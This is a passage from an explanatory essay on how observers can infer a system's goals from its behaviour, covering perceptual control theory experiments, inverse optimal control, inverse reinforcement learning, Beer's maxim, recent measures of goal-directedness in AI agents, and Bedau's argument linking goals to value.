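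Then he asked people to keep some other aspect of the display constant, without telling them which. Many were baffled until he gave them hints. They could keep the first and fourth bars level with each other, for example, or keep three bars in a straight line. Powers counted 16 possibilities, including the four single bars. Someone who keeps the first and fourth bars level lets both move up and down together, so an observer who tested only the single bars would find no control. Rejecting a guess therefore doesn't show that the system has no aim.

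### A measure of stability

The fourth step compares what happened with what would have happened without control. Marken (2014), in *Control of Size*, does this with a stability factor:

S = 1 − V_obs / V_exp

V_obs is the variable's observed variance, or its average squared distance from its mean. V_exp is the variance it would have if the system weren't controlling it. S is close to 1 when control is good, because V_obs is tiny, and close to 0 when there is no control, because the two variances are about equal.

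Without feedback, the temperature in the heated room would have had the same variance as the four disturbances, 31.25. With a gain of 100, its variance was about 0.003, so S is 0.9999. A gain of 1 halves every change in temperature, which divides the variance by four and gives an S of 0.75.

In experiments with people, the expected variance is harder to calculate because the handle also moves the bar. Powers added the variance the handle would produce to the variance the disturbance would produce, as if the two were independent. His stability factor used a different scale, on which control gives a strongly negative number. The bar a person was controlling typically scored between −4 and −9. The other bars scored between −1 and 1 in short runs, and close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

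### Area or perimeter?

*Control of Size* is a computer demonstration in which a rectangle keeps changing height, and the user moves a mouse to change its width. The task is to keep the rectangle the same size as a circle. But "size" could mean area or perimeter, and the user may not know which one they are keeping constant.

Suppose the rectangle starts at 10 by 10, with an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40, and the user is satisfied with it. As long as the height stays at 10, a user controlling either area or perimeter will leave the width at 10, so an observer can't tell which one the user is controlling. If the height becomes 12.5, a user controlling area will make the width 8, because 12.5 × 8 = 100, while a user controlling perimeter will make it 7.5, because 2 × (12.5 + 7.5) = 40.

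| Height | Width, if controlling area | Perimeter that results | Width, if controlling perimeter | Area that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 | 41 | 12 | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 41 | 7.5 | 93.75 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 44.5 | 4 | 64 |

Plotted against height, the widths in the second column lie on a curve and those in the fourth lie on a straight line.

Small disturbances make it hard to tell whether a person is controlling area or perimeter. If the person controls area perfectly while the height is set to 8, 10 and 12.5 in turn, the area never changes, so its S is 1. The perimeter would have been 36, 40 and 45 if the width had stayed at 10, but it was 41, 40 and 41, which gives an S of 0.98. With real users, whose hands are unsteady, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. If the heights are 4, 10 and 25 instead, the perimeter's S drops to 0.77. A high score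 therefore doesn't establish that a variable is the controlled one, and Marken recommends looking for the definition that scores highest.

An observer cannot use disturbances to tell whether a system is controlling an area or the square root of that area, because anything that changes one changes the other. If the area stays at 100, its square root stays at 10. The same is true of the logarithm of the area, or the cost of painting it at a fixed price per unit. If control is imperfect, the corrections might differ a little in size depending on which variable is controlled, but a difference in gain could produce the same effect. The test can show what a system keeps constant, but several descriptions may fit that equally well, and for some purposes there may be no behaviour that settles which description is right.

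The obvious description of what a system controls is sometimes wrong. When people keep a cursor level with a moving target, nearly everyone assumes that they control the vertical distance between the two. In his book *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) considered whether they instead control the angle of an imaginary line from one to the other. Moving the cursor further to the side of the target changes how much the angle responds to a vertical error, but doesn't change the vertical distance. His two participants tracked less accurately as the sideways gap widened. A model that controlled the angle predicted this decline almost perfectly (R² = .99), while one that controlled the distance did much worse (R² = .51). The distance model could also account for the decline if people overlook small vertical errors when the gap is wide, but it still matched the participants' detailed movements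 less well than the angle model did.

### Two kangaroos boxing

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) investigated how well people can identify an aim just by watching. They made a 32-second video of two men at a whiteboard. Two rubber bands are knotted together, and each man has his pen through one end of the pair. The man on the right moves his pen around. The man on the left has been told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, but the viewer doesn't hear this instruction. Whenever the other man pulls the knot away, he moves his own pen the opposite way, and both pens leave a line.

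The first study took place at university open days. None of the 102 volunteers worked out the instruction, and Willett and colleagues classed 96 of them (94 percent) as showing control blindness, meaning that they mistook a side effect of the man's actions for his aim. Many thought he was drawing something, such as a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought he was copying the man on the right, doing the opposite, or trying to stop him from drawing. Some said he was just letting the rubber band guide his pen. When the researchers suggested the right answer and showed the video again, 75 percent rated that answer likely to be correct.

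The second study was an online survey whose description mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 26 (13 percent) gave the right answer and 170 (84 percent) showed control blindness. Across all 236 people who finished the survey, those who had seen the demonstration before were much more likely to be right. Younger people and men also did somewhat better, but profession made no difference, even though 34 worked in mental health.

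In the third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the left-hand pen. Five people in the first group and four in the second gave the right answer. Willett and colleagues concluded that looking in the wrong place doesn't explain the wrong answers. They may be right, but the people told to watch the knot reported watching it only slightly more than the pen, rating the time they spent on each at 4.8 and 4.3 out of 10.

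The figures don't measure how often people misread each other in ordinary life, because the pens leave a picture and the knot doesn't, and a whiteboard encourages people to think about drawing. But the studies do show that people can miss an aim that is in plain view for half a minute.

Willett and colleagues also wrote a computer model with two feedback loops, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. It accounted for 97 percent of the variance in the man's pen movements. The model was given no picture to draw, and the other man's pen affected it only through the knot, but it produced nearly the same kangaroo. It fitted best when its reference value was slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers realised that the man was standing at an angle to the board, so the knot looked to him as if it was over the dot when it was slightly off.

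The good fit alone doesn't rule out what some viewers said, that he was doing the opposite of the man on the right. His movements were close to a mirror image of the other man's, and a model that mirrored the other pen would presumably have fitted well too. We know his aim because the experimenters gave it to him. An observer who didn't know it could test for it by pushing the knot with a finger while the right-hand pen stayed still. The man would move his pen in response if he was controlling the knot, but not if he was mirroring the other pen.

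In another experiment, Marken steered one of three cartoon figures around a screen while random disturbances pushed all three. Six people each watched 20 trials. Four did no better than chance at picking out the figure he was steering, and the other two were right about 65 percent of the time. A computer could usually identify it by finding the figure whose path had the lowest correlation with its own disturbance. The comparison was unfair because only the computer had information about the disturbances, which the test requires.

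### How a fielder catches a ball

A baseball fielder starts running long before anyone could say for certain where the ball will land. Brown University (2010) describes three theories of how fielders reach the ball. The first is that they unconsciously calculate its path and run to where it will come down. The other two are guesses about a controlled variable. Fielders might run so that the ball appears to follow a straight line across their field of view, or so that it seems to rise at a steady speed.

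The theory that fielders cancel the ball's apparent acceleration dates from 1968 and is based on α, the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres away. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, the ball is about 15 metres up after one second, 20 after two and 15 after three.

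| Where the fielder stands | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s | What the fielder sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 60 m, where it lands | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | steady rise |
| At 70 m, too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | rise slows down |
| At 50 m, too far forward | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | rise speeds up |

A fielder who runs forward when the ball's apparent rise slows down and back when it speeds up will end up in the right place to catch the ball without working out where that is. According to *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, several studies have found that catchers adjust their running to keep the acceleration of this rise close to zero.

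An ordinary fly ball is a poor test of the three theories, because a fielder who catches it will have moved roughly as all three predict. At Brown, the psychologists Fink, Foo and Warren tested eight baseball players and four softball players in virtual reality, where the researchers could make the ball do things no real ball can, such as switch from a curved path to a straight one in mid-flight. *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010) reports that the players moved as the acceleration theory predicted.

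Other psychologists had tried to settle the question by plotting the apparent paths of uncatchable balls, as seen by the fielders chasing them. One group saw straight lines, and another replotted the same data and saw acceleration. Marken showed that neither plot is good evidence of what a fielder controls. He built a computer model of a fielder that controls the ball's apparent vertical velocity and its sideways displacement from the fielder's line of gaze. Balls that flew over the model's head produced both the straight lines and the acceleration, although the model was controlling neither. When he pushed the ball from side to side in flight, its apparent sideways path correlated .98 with the disturbance, so the straight line failed the test for a controlled variable.

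The straight-line theory also did badly with real animals. When dogs chased Frisbees, which swerve unpredictably, the Frisbee's path in the dog's view was clearly not straight. Marken thought the researchers should then have dropped the theory, but they instead proposed that the dogs were maintaining a series of shorter straight lines. This proposal is harder to refute because enough short lines will fit almost any curve.

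In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose erratic flight affects the rival variables differently. A model that controlled the helicopter's apparent velocity accounted for 93 percent of the variance in the pursuers' movements, compared with 75 percent for a model that controlled its acceleration. This contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to, because anyone who keeps a velocity steady also keeps the acceleration near zero. Catchers who keep the acceleration near zero are therefore evidence for both theories. The theories make different predictions when something suddenly makes the ball rise faster. A fielder who controls velocity will try to restore the old speed, while one who controls acceleration will accept the new one. Unlike baseballs, helicopters constantly change speed like this, and people may not use the same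 method for both. Research on catching footballs, also from 2013, supported the straight-line theory.

### Weak control, moving targets and shared variables

The test works best when control is fast and strong. An observer who opens a window and watches for ten minutes will think a heating system is doing nothing if it takes an hour to respond. Powers kept his disturbances slow enough for a human hand to counter, with almost no change faster than one cycle in five seconds. When control is weak, the variable moves nearly as much as it would without control. A heater with a gain of 0.1 has an S of only 0.17, which an observer with noisy measurements might reasonably mistake for no control.

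A changing reference value can also hide good control. The woman in the shower who switched from 39 °C to a cold rinse controlled the temperature throughout, but it varied so much that its stability factor would be low. When Powers asked some people to move the bar in a slow rhythm instead of holding it still, they kept up the rhythm despite the disturbance, while their hand movements became irregular. In such cases, it is better to check whether the variable follows the disturbance than whether it stays constant, which is why the computer that monitored the cartoon figures used correlations.

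Marken points out that a system may fail to resist a disturbance simply because the disturbance was welcome. Someone who doesn't react when a colleague is cold towards him may prefer to keep his distance, in which case he would back away if the colleague became very friendly. So an observer should push a variable in both directions before concluding that it isn't controlled. Closeness is also difficult to measure, and nobody can calculate how much a cold remark ought to reduce it. Marken suggests slipping mildly disrespectful comments into a conversation to see if someone defends his self-respect, but a person who gets angry may be defending good manners instead.

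When several systems affect the same variable, the test may identify the variable without identifying who controls it. If two people in a room each have a heater with its own thermostat, the temperature will resist a draught, but the observer has to unplug one heater to learn what the other contributes. The systems may even want different things. The child who wanted to be two metres from a parent for safety and ten metres away to explore ended up at six. If p is the child's distance from the parent and both systems have a gain of G, their combined action is

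G(2 − p) + G(10 − p) = 2G(6 − p)

This is the equation for a single system with a reference value of six metres and twice the gain. If someone moved the child a little in either direction, the child would go back to six metres, and an observer using the test would infer an aim that neither system has. If the child then got bored with exploring and came back to within two metres, the observer might suspect there were two systems, but a single system whose reference value had changed would look the same.

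## Can behaviour settle which purpose a system has?

An observer who knows which variables a system controls may still not know how much each one matters. A driver braking for a red light cares about where the car stops, how fast it is going and how hard the brakes work. Engineers combine such concerns into one number, called the cost, and design the controller to minimize the total cost. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started instead with a given control law, the rule that turns measurements into action, and looked for every cost that the law minimizes. He called this the inverse problem of optimal control theory. If this problem had only one answer, we could calculate a system's purpose from its behaviour.

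### One law, two costs

Suppose a body of unit mass slides along a frictionless track. A motor pushes it with the force u = −x − 2v, where x is its position relative to a mark and v is its velocity. The first term pushes the body towards the mark and the second slows it down. If the body starts at rest one metre away, it glides to the mark without overshooting.

This law minimizes the cost x² + 2v² + u², added up until the body comes to rest at the mark. The cost counts distance, speed and effort as bad. Since v is the rate of change of x, and u is the rate of change of v, some algebra gives

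x² + 2v² + u² = (u + x + 2v)² − rate of change of (2x² + 2xv + 2v²)

Over the whole journey, the last part depends only on the start, because x and v are both zero at the end. For a body that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀,

total cost = 2x₀² + 2x₀v₀ + 2v₀² + total of (u + x + 2v)²

The motor can't change the terms that depend on the start, and a square is never negative, so the cost is lowest when u + x + 2v is always zero, which gives the law u = −x − 2v.

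Adding 2xv to the cost changes the total over the whole journey by −x₀², whatever path the body takes, because 2xv is the rate of change of x². Yet the new cost seems to include a dislike of retreating, since the added term is positive when the body moves away from the mark and negative when it moves towards it. The table compares three laws for a body that starts at rest with x₀ = 1.

| Law | Total of x² + 2v² + u² | Total of x² + 2xv + 2v² + u² |
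|---|---|---|
| u = −x − v | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| u = −x − 2v | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| u = −x − 3v | 2.17 | 1.17 |

The extra term lowers every total by 1, so the same law is still best. However often an observer pushed the body, its response would not show which cost function it is minimizing. Any other multiple of xv between about −2.8 and 2.8 would fit the behaviour equally well.

Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, showed how common this is. For linear systems with costs made of squares and products, an observer who knows the weight on effort still can't find a unique cost for the other variables unless there are as many independent controls as variables. The sliding body has two variables but only one motor, so its behaviour doesn't determine a unique cost. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) still describes the problem as generally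 ill-posed without additional information.

A deadline can supply some of that information. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that only one cost of this kind fits the behaviour in a task with a fixed number of steps, if the task is long enough, the observer knows the weight on effort, and there is no separate penalty on where the system ends up. If the sliding body's trial stops after ten seconds, wherever the body is, the extra term 2xv adds up to the final x² minus the starting x², and the final x² depends on the law. Just before the deadline, a motor that minimized the cost with this term would respond more strongly to the body's distance from the mark than one that minimized the cost without it. But a motor that minimized the cost without the term plus a penalty of x² at the finish would do the same, so the observer has to assume that there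 is no such penalty.

Some laws don't minimize any cost of this kind. Kalman proved that a stable law with one control variable is optimal for some cost if and only if one plus the loop gain has a size of at least one at every frequency, which means that feedback never makes a disturbance larger. For u = −x − 2v, the size is 1 + 1/ω², where ω is the frequency, so the law meets this condition. For u = −x − v, the size falls to about 0.87 when ω is 1.4, and feedback makes disturbances of that frequency about 15 percent larger. This law also brings the body to rest at the mark, but the only costs that match it have a weight of −1 on v², so they reward speed.

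Engineers also found negative weights when they applied the method to people. They had noticed that human operators seem to optimize something, but found it hard to say what. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a NASA report, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took published formulas for how people behave in tracking tasks and calculated what those people would be minimizing. They had too few equations to find all the weights, so they set the weight on effort to 1 and the weights on products such as xv to 0. If they had studied the sliding body, they would have reported the cost without the extra term, whichever cost was correct.

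In one set of eight formulas, the weight on the third variable was always negative. Taken literally, this means that people wanted that error to be larger. Obermayer and Muckler thought it more likely that people were minimizing something else, such as the absolute size of the error, or that the formulas left out part of what people respond to. They also pointed out that if the observer can choose any measure to minimize, every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some measure. An observer can therefore use the method to identify an aim only after deciding what kinds of aim to consider.

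### Learning what someone wants from their choices

Computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes the choices of a person or machine and tries to infer the reward behind them. Potential shaping is the counterpart of the 2xv term. Suppose every place on a map has a number of points, and a traveller who moves from one place to the next gains or loses the difference. A journey from a village with 3 points to a town with 10 then earns 7 points by any road, so the points give the traveller no reason to prefer one road to another.

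*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows exactly what choices can't determine about a reward. One common model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Under this model, behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average the same. For example, if a bus is late half the time, a passenger who values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0 will make the same choices as one who values the ride at 5 either way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same limits for a second common model, and different limits for people who always choose optimally.

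These ambiguities are not very troubling. If the bus company improves the service so that nine buses in ten are on time, the ride is worth 9 to the passenger who cares about punctuality and still 5 to the other passenger, so their choices may differ. No such change would reveal potential shaping, but potential shaping is harmless, because someone who used the wrong reward to choose for the traveller would still pick the right road. However, all these results assume that the observer already knows how people's wants lead to their actions.

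### Preferences and mistakes

The room heater described earlier has a sensor that reads two degrees low, and its dial is set to 20 °C. If p is the true temperature, the heater acts on an error of 20 − (p − 2), which equals 22 − p. A heater with an accurate sensor and its dial at 22 °C acts on the same error. If their gains are equal, the two heaters will respond identically to every draught and change in the weather. Only one has a sensor that misreads the temperature, but nobody could find out which without opening them up.

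Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove something similar about people. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

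Take a man who smokes every evening after dinner. At least four explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly, except when a craving is strong | Smokes |
| To smoke | Perfectly | Smokes |
| Not to smoke | By always taking the worst option | Smokes |
| Nothing | In a fixed way that ignores his wants | Smokes |

Asking a man what he wants doesn't settle which purpose he has, because his answer is also behaviour. He might say he wants to give up, but a man who always takes the worst option might say that too.

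Preferring the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour doesn't settle what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and the stranger explanations are very simple by this measure. Given a description of everything the man would do, a program needs only a few more lines to assign one point to each of those actions and none to any other, and to have him always choose the action with the most points. This explanation makes him perfectly rational. Reversing both his wants and his way of choosing adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity can't even distinguish what he wants from its exact opposite.

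The explanation most of us would give, that he wants to be healthy but has cravings, is probably longer, because it has to specify when he gives in to the cravings and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account of people's wants and biases would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

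Parts of this argument are firmer than others. The result about planners is a theorem. The claims about simplicity also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this by noting, for instance, that cultures differ in what they consider rational. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would still fail to separate a person's wants from their opposite.

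People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned by observation, about what is worth wanting and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these normative assumptions. We may also be able to use evidence other than behaviour, as someone does when they open the heater and test its sensor. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it is only about behaviour. But someone who looks inside a brain still has to decide which part corresponds to the dial.

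### A stable result that nobody wants

Suppose two people share an office, and each has a machine that can heat or cool it. Each machine has a gain of 100. One person's is set to 18 °C and the other's to 22 °C. If d is the temperature at which the room would settle with both machines off, then

p = d + 100(18 − p) + 100(22 − p) = (4,000 + d)/201

When d is 0, the room settles at 19.9 °C. The machine set to 18 pushes with about −190 units and the one set to 22 with about +210, so together they use about 400 units of effort to produce a net 20. Raising d to 10 warms the room by only 0.05 °C. As with the child who stopped halfway between safety and exploration, a test of the office as a single system would suggest an aim that nobody has, in this case 20 °C.

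Here the two aims belong to different people. The American sociologist Kent McClelland, who applied Powers's theory to groups, calls this collective control, and he calls the value where the variable settles a virtual reference value. That value lies closer to the aim of whoever has the higher gain. If the machine set to 22 had a gain of 300, the virtual reference value would be 21 °C. Higher gains on both sides would hold the room steadier but waste more effort, so a very stable result can indicate intense conflict.

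Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that whether a system has a goal at all depends on where an observer draws its boundary. Taken together, the two machines in the office behave as if their goal were 20 °C; taken separately, they have goals of 18 °C and 22 °C. The description with two goals is better because only it predicts that the room will warm up to about 21.8 °C if someone unplugs the machine set to 18 °C, and only it explains the electricity bill.

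### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, had a maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought it better to start from what an organization does than from what its leaders say they intend, and he saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also preferred to judge purpose from behaviour.

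In 2025, the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, against the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients would be to cure two thirds of them, when the hospital is trying to cure as many as it can and cancer is hard to cure. The purpose of New York's buses would include emitting four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, which is a side effect. The Ukrainian military's purpose would be to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia for years, when it is trying to win against an army that is also trying to win.

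Alexander adds that one side loses any war that isn't a stalemate, so the maxim implies that half of all armies exist to lose. He suggests that its supporters try rephrasing it as the claim that no system has ever failed at its purpose. When he searched social media for useful applications, he mostly found people praising the maxim without applying it, or using it to accuse the people who run a system of wanting its worst effects.

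The examples fail for different reasons, and feedback helps to separate them. If a new drug raised the hospital's cure rate to 80 percent, nobody there would try to bring it back down to 67. If the city bought electric buses, the drivers wouldn't look for other ways to burn fuel. The cure rate and the emissions are steady only because the things that affect them are steady, so neither is a controlled variable. The front line in a stalemate does resist being moved in either direction, like the temperature in the office. It would pass a test for control, but two opposing aims hold it in place.

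A defender of Beer could make a weaker claim, that failure is evidence of another aim if it persists and nobody corrects it. The strength of that evidence depends on how easy the failure is to correct. Suppose a council office promises to answer letters within 30 days but takes 90, partly because one form always goes to the wrong desk. An office that cared about its promise might have an 80 percent chance of fixing this in any given year, and one that didn't care a 20 percent chance. Three years without a fix would then favour the view that the office doesn't care by 64 to 1 (0.8³ divided by 0.2³). Failure to cure a cancer is much weaker evidence, because a cure is hard to find even for hospitals that care. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding one in any given year, and hospitals that didn't care had a 2 percent chance, three years of failure would favour indifference by only about 1.1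 to 1.

Odds as high as 64 to 1 show only that the office is indifferent to its promise, not that it wants people to wait 90 days. To show that it wants the delay, someone would have to find that the office defends it, for example by slowing down when a new clerk gets through the letters faster. But if the managers respond to the shorter queue by dismissing a clerk, they may be controlling their budget, with the delay as a side effect. The weaker claim, that the office is indifferent, is sound, but it depends on a judgement about what the organization could have done and what its members knew, which Beer's maxim was supposed to make unnecessary.

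### Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems

These problems matter in practice to AI safety researchers, who want to detect a system's aims before it causes harm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. The paper defines a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it is trying to get that thing improves predictions of what it does.

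Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The measure considers mice of every level of competence that want cheese, and keeps the one that best predicts the real mouse, which here is a mouse that gets it right 80 percent of the time. It then compares the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices with the same average for a coin toss:

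0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure allows for every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A mouse also scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than that of a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and they note that giving its score a minus sign would separate the two. But treating a negative score as avoidance assumes that a mouse that keeps missing the cheese is avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse, which wants cheese but always chooses the worst option, would behave the same way.

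When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the best possible agent's score for reaching it fell, because more agents would have reached it anyway. But the highest score among all the goals they searched stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the one the researchers had given it.

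The result depends heavily on which goals the search includes. If the goals can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because its goal can be to do whatever it does. This is the reward function that made the smoker perfectly rational. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as the agent's position. If they leave out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low, so they describe the measure as showing how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides.

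*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In some of its examples, wanting makes no difference to behaviour. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it can't do better than one wandering about. The definition gives both mice a score of 0, which is reasonable for a measure of evidence but poor for a measure of wanting.

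Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer, and it resembles Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and an experiment that distinguishes some of these possibilities will leave others open. The problem is harder still when other animals are involved. If one of two competing mice runs away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and finding out which requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such calculations soon become too large to carry out.

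Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, because a different program might have succeeded, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. They propose instead to run realistic simulations with many agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises.

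In their view, a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that such measures make the interpretation explicit by stating which goals they compare. This seems right but incomplete. Speed is also relative, and two people who measure it against the same thing will get the same figure. But *The Veto Variable* grants that the score is relative to a list of candidate goals, which someone still has to write.

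A low score can also reflect a lack of ability, as with Alexander's cancer hospital. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and others that estimates what a language model can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities on a task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that behaviour alone isn't enough and also look for the model's beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, find its way across grids to a goal square. In the smallest grids, 97 percent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 percent in the largest.

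To find out whether the other moves were mistakes, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity before the model began to reason about its move. The reconstructed maps labelled roughly 70 to 75 percent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 percent on average were right according to the reconstructed map. Many errors are therefore consistent with a model that is heading for the goal but has an inaccurate map of the grid. Some of this agreement must be chance, since two of the four moves often lead closer to any given square. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

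The maps help identify the model's beliefs, but they don't show its goal. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained the key, the model took the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could be a mistake about how to reach the goal square or a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, and a reconstruction of the grid can't distinguish the two. When they altered the internal activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the maps, the model's moves didn't change, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the information in those maps to choose its moves.

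## Does having a goal give a system a good of its own?

Reaching its goal may do a system no good. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, a guided missile turns towards an aircraft, and a bacterium swims towards sugar, all by correcting errors. It seems natural to say that the sugar is good for the bacterium, but few people would say that hitting the aircraft is good for the missile. The missile probably steers more accurately than the bacterium, so how well their feedback works can't explain the difference.

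### Bedau's argument from value

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that definitions of goals in terms of feedback fail because they leave out value. In his view, a system has a goal only if its behaviour is of value to something.

He attacks the definitions based on plasticity and persistence. They handle many biological systems well, such as the one that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 percent water. When the blood contains too much water, the kidneys remove it faster, and when it contains too little, the muscles release more. But the definitions also apply to a pendulum and a marble in a bowl.

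If the marble counted as goal-directed, nearly everything would have a goal, and a faulty system would have its fault as a goal. If a damaged thermostat held a room steadily at 30 °C, its goal would be 30 °C, and we couldn't say that it was failing. Bedau also rejects the idea that a system has a goal when people care about the state it returns to. Undiscovered forms of life have goals that nobody cares about, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

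Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring a system's variables to be independent of one another. Bedau considers several ways to interpret or strengthen this requirement, and finds that each one either admits something without a goal or excludes something with one.

| Extra condition | Why it fails, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
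| At least two independent forces restore the state | It admits a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, which work by matching one to the other |
| They are independent except where the system itself connects them | It admits the marble, since smashing the bowl breaks the connection |
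| The connection between them is complex and indirect | It admits a pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Putting a magnet under a pendulum makes its motion more complex but doesn't give it a goal. Bedau concludes that complexity doesn't make a system goal-directed, and that a rolling marble lacks value. The marble's rolling need not benefit anything, whereas a woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and Watt's governor benefits the people who use the steam engine.

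He supports this with cases that add value without changing the mechanics. In one, an animal's sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-shaped organ. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves as before, but its movement now has a function and contributes to a goal. Making the marble part of a larger system isn't enough, because a solar system of moons and comets can contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal.

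For Bedau, something is good for a thing when it promotes or forms part of that thing's own interests, which don't depend on the value anyone else places on the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because the vortex has no interests. So something can keep a thing in existence without being good for it.

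### Replies from value-free naturalists

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen uses "value-free naturalism" to mean the view that science can in principle describe everything real and that scientific facts contain no evaluations. A value-free naturalist can answer Bedau in several ways.

The failure of six conditions doesn't show that every condition will fail. All six concern the number of forces or variables and how they are connected. None requires a part that stores a reference value, and a pendulum has no such part, however many magnets and rubber bands someone adds. Bedau might ask what makes a dial's position a reference value. The answer may involve functions and therefore, in his view, value, but showing that would take a separate argument.

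The missile is also a problem for Bedau. A missile that locks on to an airliner by mistake follows it just as accurately as it would follow a bomber. It seems to have a goal, though hitting the airliner benefits nobody. Bedau could reply that people build missiles for the sake of some benefit, even if this one doesn't provide it. The goal would then depend on why the missile exists rather than on whether reaching it does any good.

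Nguyen weakens the requirement by asking only for some benefit, not a benefit on balance. If a man is being tortured so badly that staying alive is no longer good for him overall, his heart still has the function of pumping blood, because staying alive remains good for him in one respect. This seems right about the heart, but it doesn't help with the airliner.

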